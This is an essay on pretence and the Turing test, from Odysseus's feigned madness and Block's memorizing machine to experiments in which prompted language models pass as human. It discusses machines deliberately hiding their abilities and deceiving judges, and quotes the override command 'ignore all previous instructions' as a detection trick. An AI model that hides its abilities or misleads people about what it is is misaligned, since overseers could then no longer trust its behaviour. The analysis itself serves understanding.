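# Telling real intelligence, understanding and sanity from pretence, up to superintelligence

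## What does it mean to feign a state of mind?

Feigning is deliberately producing the outward signs of a state or ability that is absent, or suppressing the signs of one that is present. It matters wherever someone has to judge a mind by what it says and does. Philosophers took it up as part of the old problem of how anyone knows what other people think and feel. Psychiatrists encounter it in patients and defendants. Since the mid-twentieth century, people have also had to ask whether a machine that converses sensibly is thinking or only seems to be.

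Greek legend has a clear case of feigned madness. Odysseus, king of Ithaca, did not want to join the expedition against Troy, so he pretended to be mad when envoys came to fetch him. In the usual version, he yoked an ox to a horse or an ass, ploughed with them and sowed salt. Palamedes, one of the envoys, suspected a trick and laid Odysseus's infant son Telemachus in front of the plough. Odysseus stopped at once, and had to go to the war. The story is not in the *Odyssey*; the University at Buffalo's *Odysseus' Induction* traces it to an ancient summary of another epic, the *Cypria*. In a rougher version, in Apollodorus's *Epitome* (translated by James Frazer in 1921), Palamedes snatches the child from his mother and draws a sword, and the frightened father confesses.

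By feigning madness, Odysseus also hides his sanity. Hiding a state or ability one has is called dissimulation, and people often do it without an act as elaborate as his. For example, a hiker who chats cheerfully while walking on a sprained ankle is only keeping her pain to herself. Odysseus also had something to gain, which makes his act an early case of malingering, the faking of illness for an outside benefit.

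### What pretending requires

Lucian, a Greek satirist, describes a picture of the scene in which Palamedes is also acting, meeting the sham madness with sham anger. Anscombe and J. L. Austin both started from the example of sham anger in their 1958 papers, each titled "Pretending". They were answering Errol Bedford, who had argued that anger is not a feeling. *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending* (Bayne, 2003) explains that Bedford then needed another way to distinguish angry people from people who only act angry. He answered that pretence has a limit. In his view, a man who behaves angrily and goes so far as to smash the furniture has passed that limit, and he can't show that he was pretending by protesting afterwards that he never felt angry.

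J. L. Austin argued in *Pretending* (1958) that how far someone goes in acting angry does not settle whether the anger is real. A man who scowls, stamps, and then viciously bites the carpet may still be pretending, because ruining a carpet may be worth it to him if a great deal depends on being believed. Someone who merely stamps, or does nothing conspicuous at all, may be truly angry.

Austin did accept that a pretender can go too far. In his example, a party guest told to pretend to be a hyena goes down on all fours, attempts a hideous laugh and then bites a real piece out of somebody's calf. The guest can no longer plead that he was only pretending, but he has not become a hyena either. He has gone beyond what the party allowed, and that limit depends on the occasion. Austin adds that a man whom Nero ordered to play a hyena in the arena might be unwise to stop short of the bite. Showing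 that behaviour is not mere pretending therefore does not show that it is real.

Pretending to do something physical can turn into actually doing it. If the guest had been asked to pretend to take a bite out of someone's calf and had sunk his teeth in, he would really have bitten it. Austin thinks anger is different because being angry is more than behaving a certain way in public. He mentions that a man may work himself into a real rage by acting one, but treats this as rare. Madness seems to be like anger here, since Odysseus could have sown salt until nightfall without that making him mad.

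Austin argues that a performance is a pretence because it hides something. In his example, a man cleans a house's windows, and cleans them well, while taking note of the valuables inside. The cleaning is a pretence because it covers up what he is really doing. In what Austin calls the basic case, the pretender performs in front of others, intending them to believe one thing about him in order to disguise another. The performance must also be distinctively like the thing it imitates. A guest who pretends to be a hyena by lying down and appearing to sleep fails, because people sleep too.

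G. E. M. Anscombe, in a reply collected in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, found this too narrow. One can pretend to be angry in a letter, and a vegetarian in a country that persecutes vegetarians can pretend to eat meat by having the butcher deliver conspicuously to the house. Neither pretence requires anyone to watch a performance. Her own formula was "trying to appear what you are not", where "trying" applies to "what you are not" as well as to "appear". A man can therefore pretend to be poisoned when, unknown to him, someone has poisoned him. So catching a person putting on a state does not prove that he is free of it.

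She also disputed the window-cleaner example. The man falsely presents himself as going about his ordinary work, so she saw no need to say that he is pretending to do what he is really doing. Bayne suggests that he is pretending merely to be cleaning the windows, rather than merely pretending to clean them. That description seems better, and it keeps what both philosophers wanted.

The two hardly differ on intent. Nobody pretends by accident, and a man who scowls because he is thinking hard is not feigning anger, even if he misleads people. Anscombe asked why a six-month-old baby cannot pretend to be in pain. The baby may well have a purpose, such as being picked up. But a pretender also needs the idea that it can get something by *seeming* to be in a certain state, and there is no reason to credit the baby with more than the idea that it can get something by roaring. Her harder case is a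 dog that was once lame, received a lot of kindness for it, and goes on limping until it sees a rabbit, when it runs without a limp. She says it doesn't matter whether we call that pretending, so long as the facts are clear. The dog's reaction to the rabbit shows that it is no longer lame, roughly as Odysseus's reaction to the infant showed that he was not mad.

According to Anscombe, an observer can detect even flawlessly feigned anger by looking beyond the performance. Anger usually has an object and an aim as well as an expression and some feelings, and an actor's skill mostly covers the expression. If the thing a man is raging about suits him extremely well, and he knows it, an observer can conclude that the rage is a sham without finding a single slip in it. Feigned pain is harder to detect because a brief pain need not be about anything or aim at anything. If the sufferer's behaviour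 is consistent, there may be no way to tell whether the pain is genuine. Asking won't help, because someone who suspects the groans is unlikely to accept the word of the person groaning.

### Pain without signs, and signs without pain

*Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) argues against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about minds can be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour, or at least that some statements about behaviour follow from them by the meaning of the words. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who, for ideological reasons, have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and if asked, they say so in pleasant voices.

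A behaviourist might reply that the community's children would still cry, and that their crying entitles us to speak of pain in the community. So Putnam supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language and sharing the creed. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who no longer even admit to having pains and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking, without showing any sign of it, that he will scream if this lasts another minute and that screaming would disgrace his family.

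The opposite case is a community of perfect pain-pretenders, who feel nothing but groan and flinch whenever a person in pain would. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses the two cases to argue that no behavioural tendency is necessary or sufficient for pain. The super-super-spartans have the pain without the tendency, and an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain is enough to produce the pretenders' behaviour.

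Putnam argues that pain is a cause of behaviour, and that a cause is not made up of its effects. He compares pain with polio. Once doctors had found the virus, they concluded that some patients with every textbook symptom had never had polio. Pain also produces its usual effects only in someone with suitable beliefs and desires, and the spartans' are unusual.

Putnam argued that these stories do not show that other minds are unknowable. By hypothesis, *overt behaviour* cannot distinguish a super-super-spartan from someone who has never felt pain, but brain activity still might. Suppose that scientists detect waves coming from human brains, and that a simple code turns the waves into English that matches what people are thinking. If the spartans' brains give off the same waves, and these decode into complaints about unbearable pain, then we can conclude that the spartans are in pain, since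 coherent English does not come out of a brain by chance.

Putnam also considered whether the spartans could be faking the waves. He imagined a second kind of wave, absent in humans, that decodes as gloating over how well the first kind is fooling the Earth people. Anyone who detected it would have to start doubting again. Without such a sign, he thought the suspicion was idle, because a scientist has to rule out the reasonable alternatives, not every conceivable one. The argument is persuasive for creatures with human brains, which is the case he relied on. He conceded that the suspicion gains some plausibility if their brains are quite unlike ours.

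### What someone would do and what someone could do

A woman who speaks fluent Italian sits on a train while two strangers talk rudely about her in Italian. She keeps a blank face and shrugs when one of them asks her a question. Her *disposition* (what she would do if prompted) is that of someone who doesn't speak Italian, but she keeps her *capacity* (what she could do if prompted and she wanted to).

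Block uses conditionals to distinguish dispositions from capacities. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "given this input, this output follows". For a capacity, the form is "given this input *and this inner state*, this output follows". In people, the inner state includes beliefs and desires, along with working ears and a working tongue.

Dissimulation changes the disposition but not the capacity. In Putnam's story, an outsider converts one of the super-spartans to ordinary ways, and the convert begins to wince and cry out like anybody else, while reporting that his pains are no worse than before. He had the capacity to wince before his conversion too. An observer who only keeps prompting will learn about dispositions. To learn about a hidden capacity, the observer has to change what the person wants, or find a prompt the person would rather respond to than keep up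 the act. Palamedes found such a prompt by putting Odysseus's son in the furrow, which made Odysseus want to handle the plough sensibly, as he had been able to do the whole time.

The pain-pretenders are the opposite case, since they show all the behaviour of pain without being in pain. It is less obvious that intelligence can be feigned this way because, as Block points out, it seems that anything able to pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent.

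### How much a sign is worth

Most pretenders are imperfect, so their behaviour gives some evidence of whether the state is real or feigned. The *evidence ratio* of an observation is its probability if the state is real divided by its probability if the state is feigned. A ratio above 1 favours the real state, a ratio below 1 favours pretence, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

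Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 in 100 mad kings would plough wildly when the envoys arrive, and that 60 in 100 pretenders would too, having chosen it because it looks mad. The ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.60, which is 1. The envoys therefore could not tell from the ploughing whether a king was mad, however long they watched.

Suppose that 20 in 100 madmen would stop the plough for the child, and 95 in 100 pretenders would. The ratio of madmen to pretenders for stopping is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21. The observer multiplies his initial odds of madness by this ratio. If Palamedes thought madness and pretence equally likely beforehand, he should put the chance of real madness at about 17 per cent after seeing Odysseus stop. Had Odysseus ploughed on, the ratio would have been 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16, and the chance of real madness would have risen to about 94 per cent.

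So the test works because a madman and a pretender would probably act differently in front of the child, whereas they act alike in front of the envoys. It also relies on guesses about madness and about Odysseus. If madness usually left a father's love intact, so that 90 in 100 madmen also stopped, the ratio would be about 0.95 and stopping would be almost no evidence of pretence. And a colder man than Odysseus, or one who was sure that Palamedes would pull the baby away in time, could have kept going and stayed at home.

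In these terms, a perfect pretender is someone whose behaviour always has a ratio of 1. The super-super-spartans are perfect pretenders, which is why Putnam looked for evidence in their brains.

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets out the rules. An interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and must then say which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes of questioning, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing.

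Odysseus's examiner was as clever as he was, according to the University at Buffalo retelling, and thought of a situation Odysseus had not prepared for. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, so a human who set that kind of trap for one would be much less clever than it.

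## Could something unintelligent pretend perfectly to be intelligent?

The woman on the train could hide her Italian by keeping a blank face. If she knew no Italian and wanted to pass for a speaker, she would have to reply in good Italian to whatever the strangers said, and it is hard to see what she would then be faking. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber contrasts fluency with illness. A boy called Peter may pretend to be sick to get out of school, because he can complain of an illness without having it. But if someone has talked with Pietro for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to tell her that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship. Shieber thinks that philosophers who reject the Turing test treat intelligence like an illness, while those who accept it treat it like fluency in Italian.

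The argument that nothing unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent has two premises:

1. A perfect pretender would have to answer aptly whatever anyone said to it.
2. Anything that can answer aptly whatever anyone says to it is intelligent.

If both are true, anything that pretended perfectly to be intelligent would be intelligent, so it would not be pretending. "Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than somebody else.

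The first premise follows from the definition of perfect pretence. If an intelligent being would answer some question well and the pretender would answer it badly, an observer could ask that question and learn something from the reply. An appropriate reply doesn't have to be clever, though. In one of Block's examples, the interrogator says "Let's see you talk nonsense", so nonsense is an appropriate reply.

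The second premise is the controversial one. Block shows its appeal by comparing intelligence with pain. People who want to appear to be in pain can groan convincingly without feeling any, but it seems that something with no intelligence could not give apt answers, however much it wanted to appear intelligent. The likely reason is that pretending requires working out what to say or do, which takes intelligence but not pain.

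Some people deny that producing the results of thought amounts to thinking. In Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test" (*Scientific American*, 1981), Pat, a biology student, points out that a hurricane simulated on a computer doesn't flood the machine room, and doubts that simulated thinking is any more real. Sandy, a philosophy student, replies that a detailed enough simulation could include people who feel the wind and rain, and that Pat should look for the storm from inside the simulation. This probably won't persuade Pat, because it assumes that simulated people can feel. But simulated thinking, unlike simulated rain, can have real results outside the computer, which helps Sandy's case. If a simulated mathematician produces a correct proof, anyone can use it.

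### The memorizing machine

Block rejects the second premise. He describes a machine that would answer sensibly for an hour, whatever anyone typed, and argues that it would not think at all. He wants to refute the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He leaves the human judge out of this definition because a judge may be gullible, or prejudiced against a thinking machine with a "machinish" style. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

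To build the machine, a very large and clever team starts with every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. The number of strings is immense but finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time. The team keeps the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team gives that speaker a definite personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's. The team then records these strings on tape.

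When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. In a smaller version, the team writes only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say and arranges the conversations as a branching tree, so that shared openings aren't stored repeatedly.

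In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, gives a sample conversation between a judge and a table-lookup machine. The judge remarks that it is sunny, and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. The judge admits to lying. The machine looks up the conversation so far and finds its next line, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" McDermott adds that the team building the table would have to record pauses as well as words. Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, would probably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and the judge would soon detect a machine that ignored this.

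Block concludes that "the machine has the intelligence of a toaster". Any cleverness it shows belongs to the people who filled its tapes, so if it makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and just copying each one's moves to the other board.

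A two-way radio also gives sensible replies without being intelligent, but a person at the other end has to hear each question. Nobody hears the questions put to Block's machine, because the team finished its work before the conversation began. The machine itself therefore has the capacity to reply, which is all the definition required.

Block denies that his argument would make every computer's intelligence belong to its programmers. If people build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents did to produce it. The tape machine is unintelligent because all it does is match strings and read out the next line. It would be no more intelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident instead of being written by people.

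Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Under psychologism, intelligent beings need not process information as humans do. He imagines Martians who make films we enjoy and publish in our journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. Calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. Psychologism implies only that *some* ways of producing apt answers, such as looking them all up, are not intelligent.

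The machine is not pretending, because pretending is deliberate and the machine, as Block acknowledges, has no desires or intentions. A person who memorized the tapes to look clever would be pretending, but would also have at least modest thoughts. So the example does not show that an unintelligent thing could set out to deceive anyone. But someone judging only by the conversation would be misled just as badly as if the machine were pretending.

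### Does the table itself think?

McDermott thinks Block dismisses the machine too quickly. He imagines that psychologists one day write an ordinary program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. The program runs in a loop. It reads a remark, reacts to it using what it knows, updates what it knows and waits for the next remark. Compilers, which prepare programs to run, often speed up a loop by writing out some of its repetitions in advance. In principle, a tool could write out all of them. It would list everything the judge might say first, calculate the program's reaction to each remark, then list everything the judge might say second, and so on until it had covered the whole hour of conversation.

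The process ends with a giant list of conditions and replies, equivalent to Block's table. The program can still do exactly what it could before, and McDermott sees no plausible point in the process at which it stops being intelligent. He concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

This shows that the table need not come from a team of writers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the table's intelligence. To fill in the replies, the tool has to calculate how the model would react to every possible remark, so any thinking the model does happens while the table is being built. McDermott refuses to count a table filled in by actors, because the judge would in effect be talking to the actors with a delay. By the same reasoning, a judge who talks to McDermott's own table is talking to the model with a delay.

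His account of Bertha's husband also suggests what the table has lost. The model stores the fact that her husband's name is Herb, and can use it in any conversation. In the table, "Herb" appears in a huge number of separate replies, and no stored fact connects them any longer. Block said his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and admitted he could not say much about what richness is. It seems to consist at least partly in using a single piece of knowledge for many purposes.

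Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. If he is right, Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. The objection works only if the machine's conversation differs from a person's in some relevant way, and Block had considered two such differences.

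One objection is that tapes recorded last year contain nothing about this morning's news. Block answers that intelligence does not require knowledge of current events, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. The other objection is that the machine has nothing to say after its hour is up. Block replies that people stop too, since few could keep talking for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. He accepts that people stop because they tire or die, not because they run out of answers, but says that anyone who draws this distinction is already talking about inner mechanisms, as he thinks we must. Within the hour, the machine's replies are by construction as sensible as a person's, so they give little support to Ben-Yami's objection.

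### How long could the machine keep talking?

The machine would be enormous. Block took an old estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words and arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go in 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

McDermott's count is worse. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and finds about 10^367 possible remarks for every turn. The table could not fit into the universe even if it covered only the judge's first remark. For an hour with some fifty exchanges, he puts the whole tree at about 10^17,500 branching points. (His own figures multiply out to more like 10^18,350, but at this size it hardly matters.)

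Shieber regards memorization as the best argument against a behavioural test of intelligence, as he wrote in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore asked how long a conversation such a machine could sustain if it used all the storage that physics allows. Each bit of conversation is like a choice between two equally likely continuations, so every further bit doubles the number of conversations the machine must have on tape. If *S* is the storage in bits and *β* is the number of bits of conversation per second, the longest conversation the machine can handle, in seconds, is

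*t* = log₂(*S*) / *β*.

For *β*, Shieber assumes 200 words a minute, five characters a word and one bit a character, which comes to 16.67 bits a second. This estimate favours the machine, because at five bits a word the judge has, in effect, only 32 equally likely choices for each next word.

For *S*, Shieber assumes that the machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres long. This is far more than physicists think possible. A machine the size of the universe, whose radius he takes as half its age in light-years, would then hold about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing 610 bits by 16.67 bits a second gives 36.6 seconds.

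To talk for even 37 seconds, the machine would have to read its tapes instantly. A signal from a tape more than 37 light-seconds away would arrive after the conversation was over, so those tapes are useless. Without them the machine holds less and can't talk for as long, so still more tapes are too far away to use. The calculation settles at 27.1 seconds, with a machine 27.1 light-seconds in radius. Shieber points out that this result no longer depends on the age of the universe.

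| Machine | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| As big as the universe | 1 bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| As big as a universe ten times older | 1 bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| As big as possible if signals must arrive in time | 1 bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| As big as the Earth | 1 bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 1 bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
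| One mile in radius | 1 terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The times vary so little because they depend on the logarithm of the storage. Doubling the storage adds 0.06 seconds of conversation, and adding a full second takes about 100,000 times as much storage. At the more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the mile-radius machine could keep up a conversation for only about nineteen words. Physicists have reason to think that the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. On that assumption, even the largest usable machine could keep up a conversation for only about 18 seconds.

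### Does it matter that the machine could not exist?

Block knew that his machine might be physically impossible, but replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were simply the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. We can describe the memorizing machine without contradicting ourselves, so the definition is wrong even if the tapes the machine needs would not fit in the universe.

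Shieber's calculation does not affect this argument, and in 2007 he accepted that Block is right in principle. In a Usenet post, the philosopher David Chalmers also agreed with Block "in principle", though reluctantly, because the tapes would fill so many cubic light-years.

Block also argued that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replied that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter can be divided. Block further argued that any law the machine breaks is presumably a law of physics. Human psychology could be the same in a world where matter could store more information, so the definition of intelligence isn't a law of psychology either.

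To judge whether a particular speaker is intelligent, an observer needs to know how probable apt conversation would be if the speaker were not intelligent. A machine that cannot exist adds nothing to that probability. By the calculation above, after half a minute of unrestricted conversation the observer can be as sure as physics allows that the speaker is not relying on a complete table of replies. In the 2014 paper, Shieber concludes that the memorizing-machine objection is invalid. That is right if the Turing test is a way of finding out about speakers in this universe, but wrong if intelligence is supposed to consist in passing the test.

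### Could a smaller machine do it?

The calculation rules out only complete tables. Block suggested several ways to make the machine smaller. The team could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. It could also accept imperfect replies, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A hybrid machine might then need only relatively few trees and some conversational tricks.

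Limiting the vocabulary would save little, because Shieber's estimate already assumes so few choices for each word. The tricks are harder to assess. McDermott objects that so much would have to be left out that the program would depend almost entirely on these supposed tricks. If a program of ordinary size could keep up an hour's conversation on any subject, its "tricks" would include ways of representing knowledge and following a topic, and the program would no longer be obviously unintelligent. He thinks that anyone who says a trivial program could do this has to produce one.

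Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* uses a much simpler case to argue that size limits can make it impossible to fake an ability without having it. A man who doesn't know how to add sits in a room with an instruction book. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the sums. A book that listed the answers would need an entry for each of about 10^200 lists, and Shieber's most generous estimate of the storage capacity of the universe is about 10^184 bits. A book that a man could use must therefore give a method. The method may use base ten or another base, but if it always gives the right sum, it is a method of addition, and a man who learns the book by heart has learned to add.

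In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding Chinese. Levesque considers a simpler room, where the task is to add twenty numbers, and concludes that even this behaviour requires appropriate mental qualities. Conversation is surely harder than adding twenty numbers, so he expects no trick to be enough for conversation either.

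The example is good evidence that nobody could fake addition on that scale with a book of any practical size. It is weaker evidence about mental qualities, because a pocket calculator really does add, and few people would say that it understands numbers. The step from addition to conversation is also less secure than it looks. Addition is a single well-defined task, so we can say what all correct methods have in common, but nobody can yet do that for conversation.

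### Passing as statistical evidence

In a 2007 paper, Shieber gives up the claim that passing a Turing test *logically* guarantees intelligence and asks how often an unintelligent speaker would pass. He takes the idea from interactive proofs, in which a checker asks questions that a bluffer has only a tiny chance of answering correctly. An unintelligent speaker might pass by luck or by memory, and Shieber addresses each possibility separately.

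A machine that typed letters at random could, just possibly, produce a sensible conversation. Shieber compares the judge's task to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at it. If 75 out of 100 random throws land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half of the board is red. Now suppose that a speaker counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge picks *k* sequences at random and passes the speaker if it handles more than three quarters of them. A speaker without the capacity would then pass with a probability of less than

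e^(−*k*/16).

The chance of passing by luck is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A capable speaker that can handle 99 per cent of all sequences will almost always pass, so passing 100 of them is at least 500 times as likely with a real capacity as by luck.

Sampling alone can't rule out memorized answers, because Block's machine also has a real capacity to answer. So Shieber also needs a limit on the speaker's size. A tape covering only the questions the judge asks would grow in proportion to their length. But the sample is evidence that the speaker could also have handled at least half of the questions the judge didn't ask, and the tape needed for those doubles with every added bit. Shieber rounded his estimate of the universe's capacity up from 10^184 to 10^200 bits, and found that the tape would exceed it at about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words. If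 his estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, 800 words would still be enough.

So if a speaker passes many tests of at least a minute each, it almost certainly has a general capacity for conversation that doesn't come from memorization. Shieber adds that anything with such a capacity is intelligent. Block had already answered a similar proposal by arguing that a limit on memory is a condition on how the speaker works inside, so anyone who adds one has conceded his point. He is right, but the concession matters little to an observer if a minute of conversation is enough to show that the speaker meets the condition.

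A more serious worry is that a compact machine might still be unintelligent. Block imagined a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would need no giant table, and he thought it arguable that the computer would not be thinking, even while it reproduced you doing philosophy. According to Shieber, Block later told him that this went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from memorization and leaves open that a better argument might succeed.

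The statistics also depend on how the judge asks the questions. A demonstrator who keeps to subjects that a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript, but it will be almost worthless to readers who don't know how the demonstrator chose the questions. Shieber also gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once. Like Jones with his grandmasters, it passes each judge's messages to the other, so the intelligent being each judge is talking to is the other judge.

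## How well do people tell machines from humans?

Alan Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, includes a short example of the questioning he had in mind. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying they could never write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

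Turing does not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its arithmetic, which would be too accurate. He replies that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The pause serves the same purpose, since even a 1950 computer could add two such numbers in far less than a second. A machine is much more likely than a person to answer quickly and correctly, so the test rewards it for hiding what it does better than people.

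ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged the words around them by fixed rules, so that "I am very unhappy these days" could come back as "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can ask such questions without knowing anything about the subject. Many users still credited it with understanding and empathy (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, *Judging the Judges*, 2025). Researchers still call this the ELIZA effect, and it is the usual reason for doubting the value of human judges' verdicts.

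The largest experiment with modern language models was an online game with over 1.5 million players. According to *Who are you?* (2026), each player chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character, then guessed which it was. Players were right in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a machine. With only one partner per game, they had to compare that partner with a general idea of what people are like. In Turing's arrangement, the judge talks to a machine and a person side by side, which ought to make the machine easier to identify.

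### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best evidence on Turing's own arrangement comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego, where the two had worked together, and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with the human and the machine at once for up to five minutes, then chose which was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that speed wouldn't give it away. The median conversation had eight messages.

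The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news and local knowledge, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts with seven models.

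The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

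When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked the real person only 27% of the time. Their verdict "this one is the human" therefore had an evidence ratio of 0.27 divided by 0.73, or about 0.37, which means the opposite verdict was more likely to be right. The ratio was about 3.3 against ELIZA, so the judges were paying attention and could identify a weak machine.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance against it. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, which is one reason they included ELIZA. This isn't a problem for GPT-4.5, because judges in both groups took it for the human clearly more than half the time. LLaMa's result among undergraduates is less certain. They took it for the human in 45% of 108 games, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so they may have done somewhat better than chance.

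Requiring that judges be right no more than 50% of the time is stricter than Turing's prediction, which was that they would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 fulfilled that prediction even with the basic prompt, but *Who are you?* points out that Turing did not make it the criterion for passing.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a real person because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a real person may fit that idea badly. One could object that if judges chose the machine as the human 73% of the time, the two were distinguishable, and anyone who reversed every verdict would have done well. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed to a judge. They add that the human witnesses might have matched the machine if they had also been told to play an introverted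 nineteen-year-old who uses slang. Reversing the verdicts would help only a judge who already knew which machine and which prompt to expect.

Because five minutes is short, the researchers ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Over 396 games with 205 new online participants, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Online participants had picked LLaMa 65% of the time in the five-minute games, but chance could explain the drop. The judges had nearly three times as many messages to go on as in the shorter games, but still did no better than random guessing against either model.

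### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The judges who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions with a command like "ignore all previous instructions". A person would probably find such a command funny or baffling, whereas a model might obey it. These judges were looking for a situation in which a person and a machine would behave differently, as Palamedes did with the child. Few judges tried this, though, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better judges in general. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least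 useful approaches, because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model has plenty to imitate.

When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. The most reliable reasons were how directly a witness dealt with questions and what it didn't know. One judge correctly identified a witness as human because it lacked a piece of knowledge that "any AI should know". ELIZA won some games because judges didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably better at telling humans from machines.

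### A test in Finnish

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a language model to do worse in Finnish because it would have had much less text to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish is quite different from the written standard. In earlier research, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had struggled to pass as members of the majority. Their paper, *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), describes 36 games they ran in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 as the impostor. The judge wrote a question, read two answers side by side and said which came from the human. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

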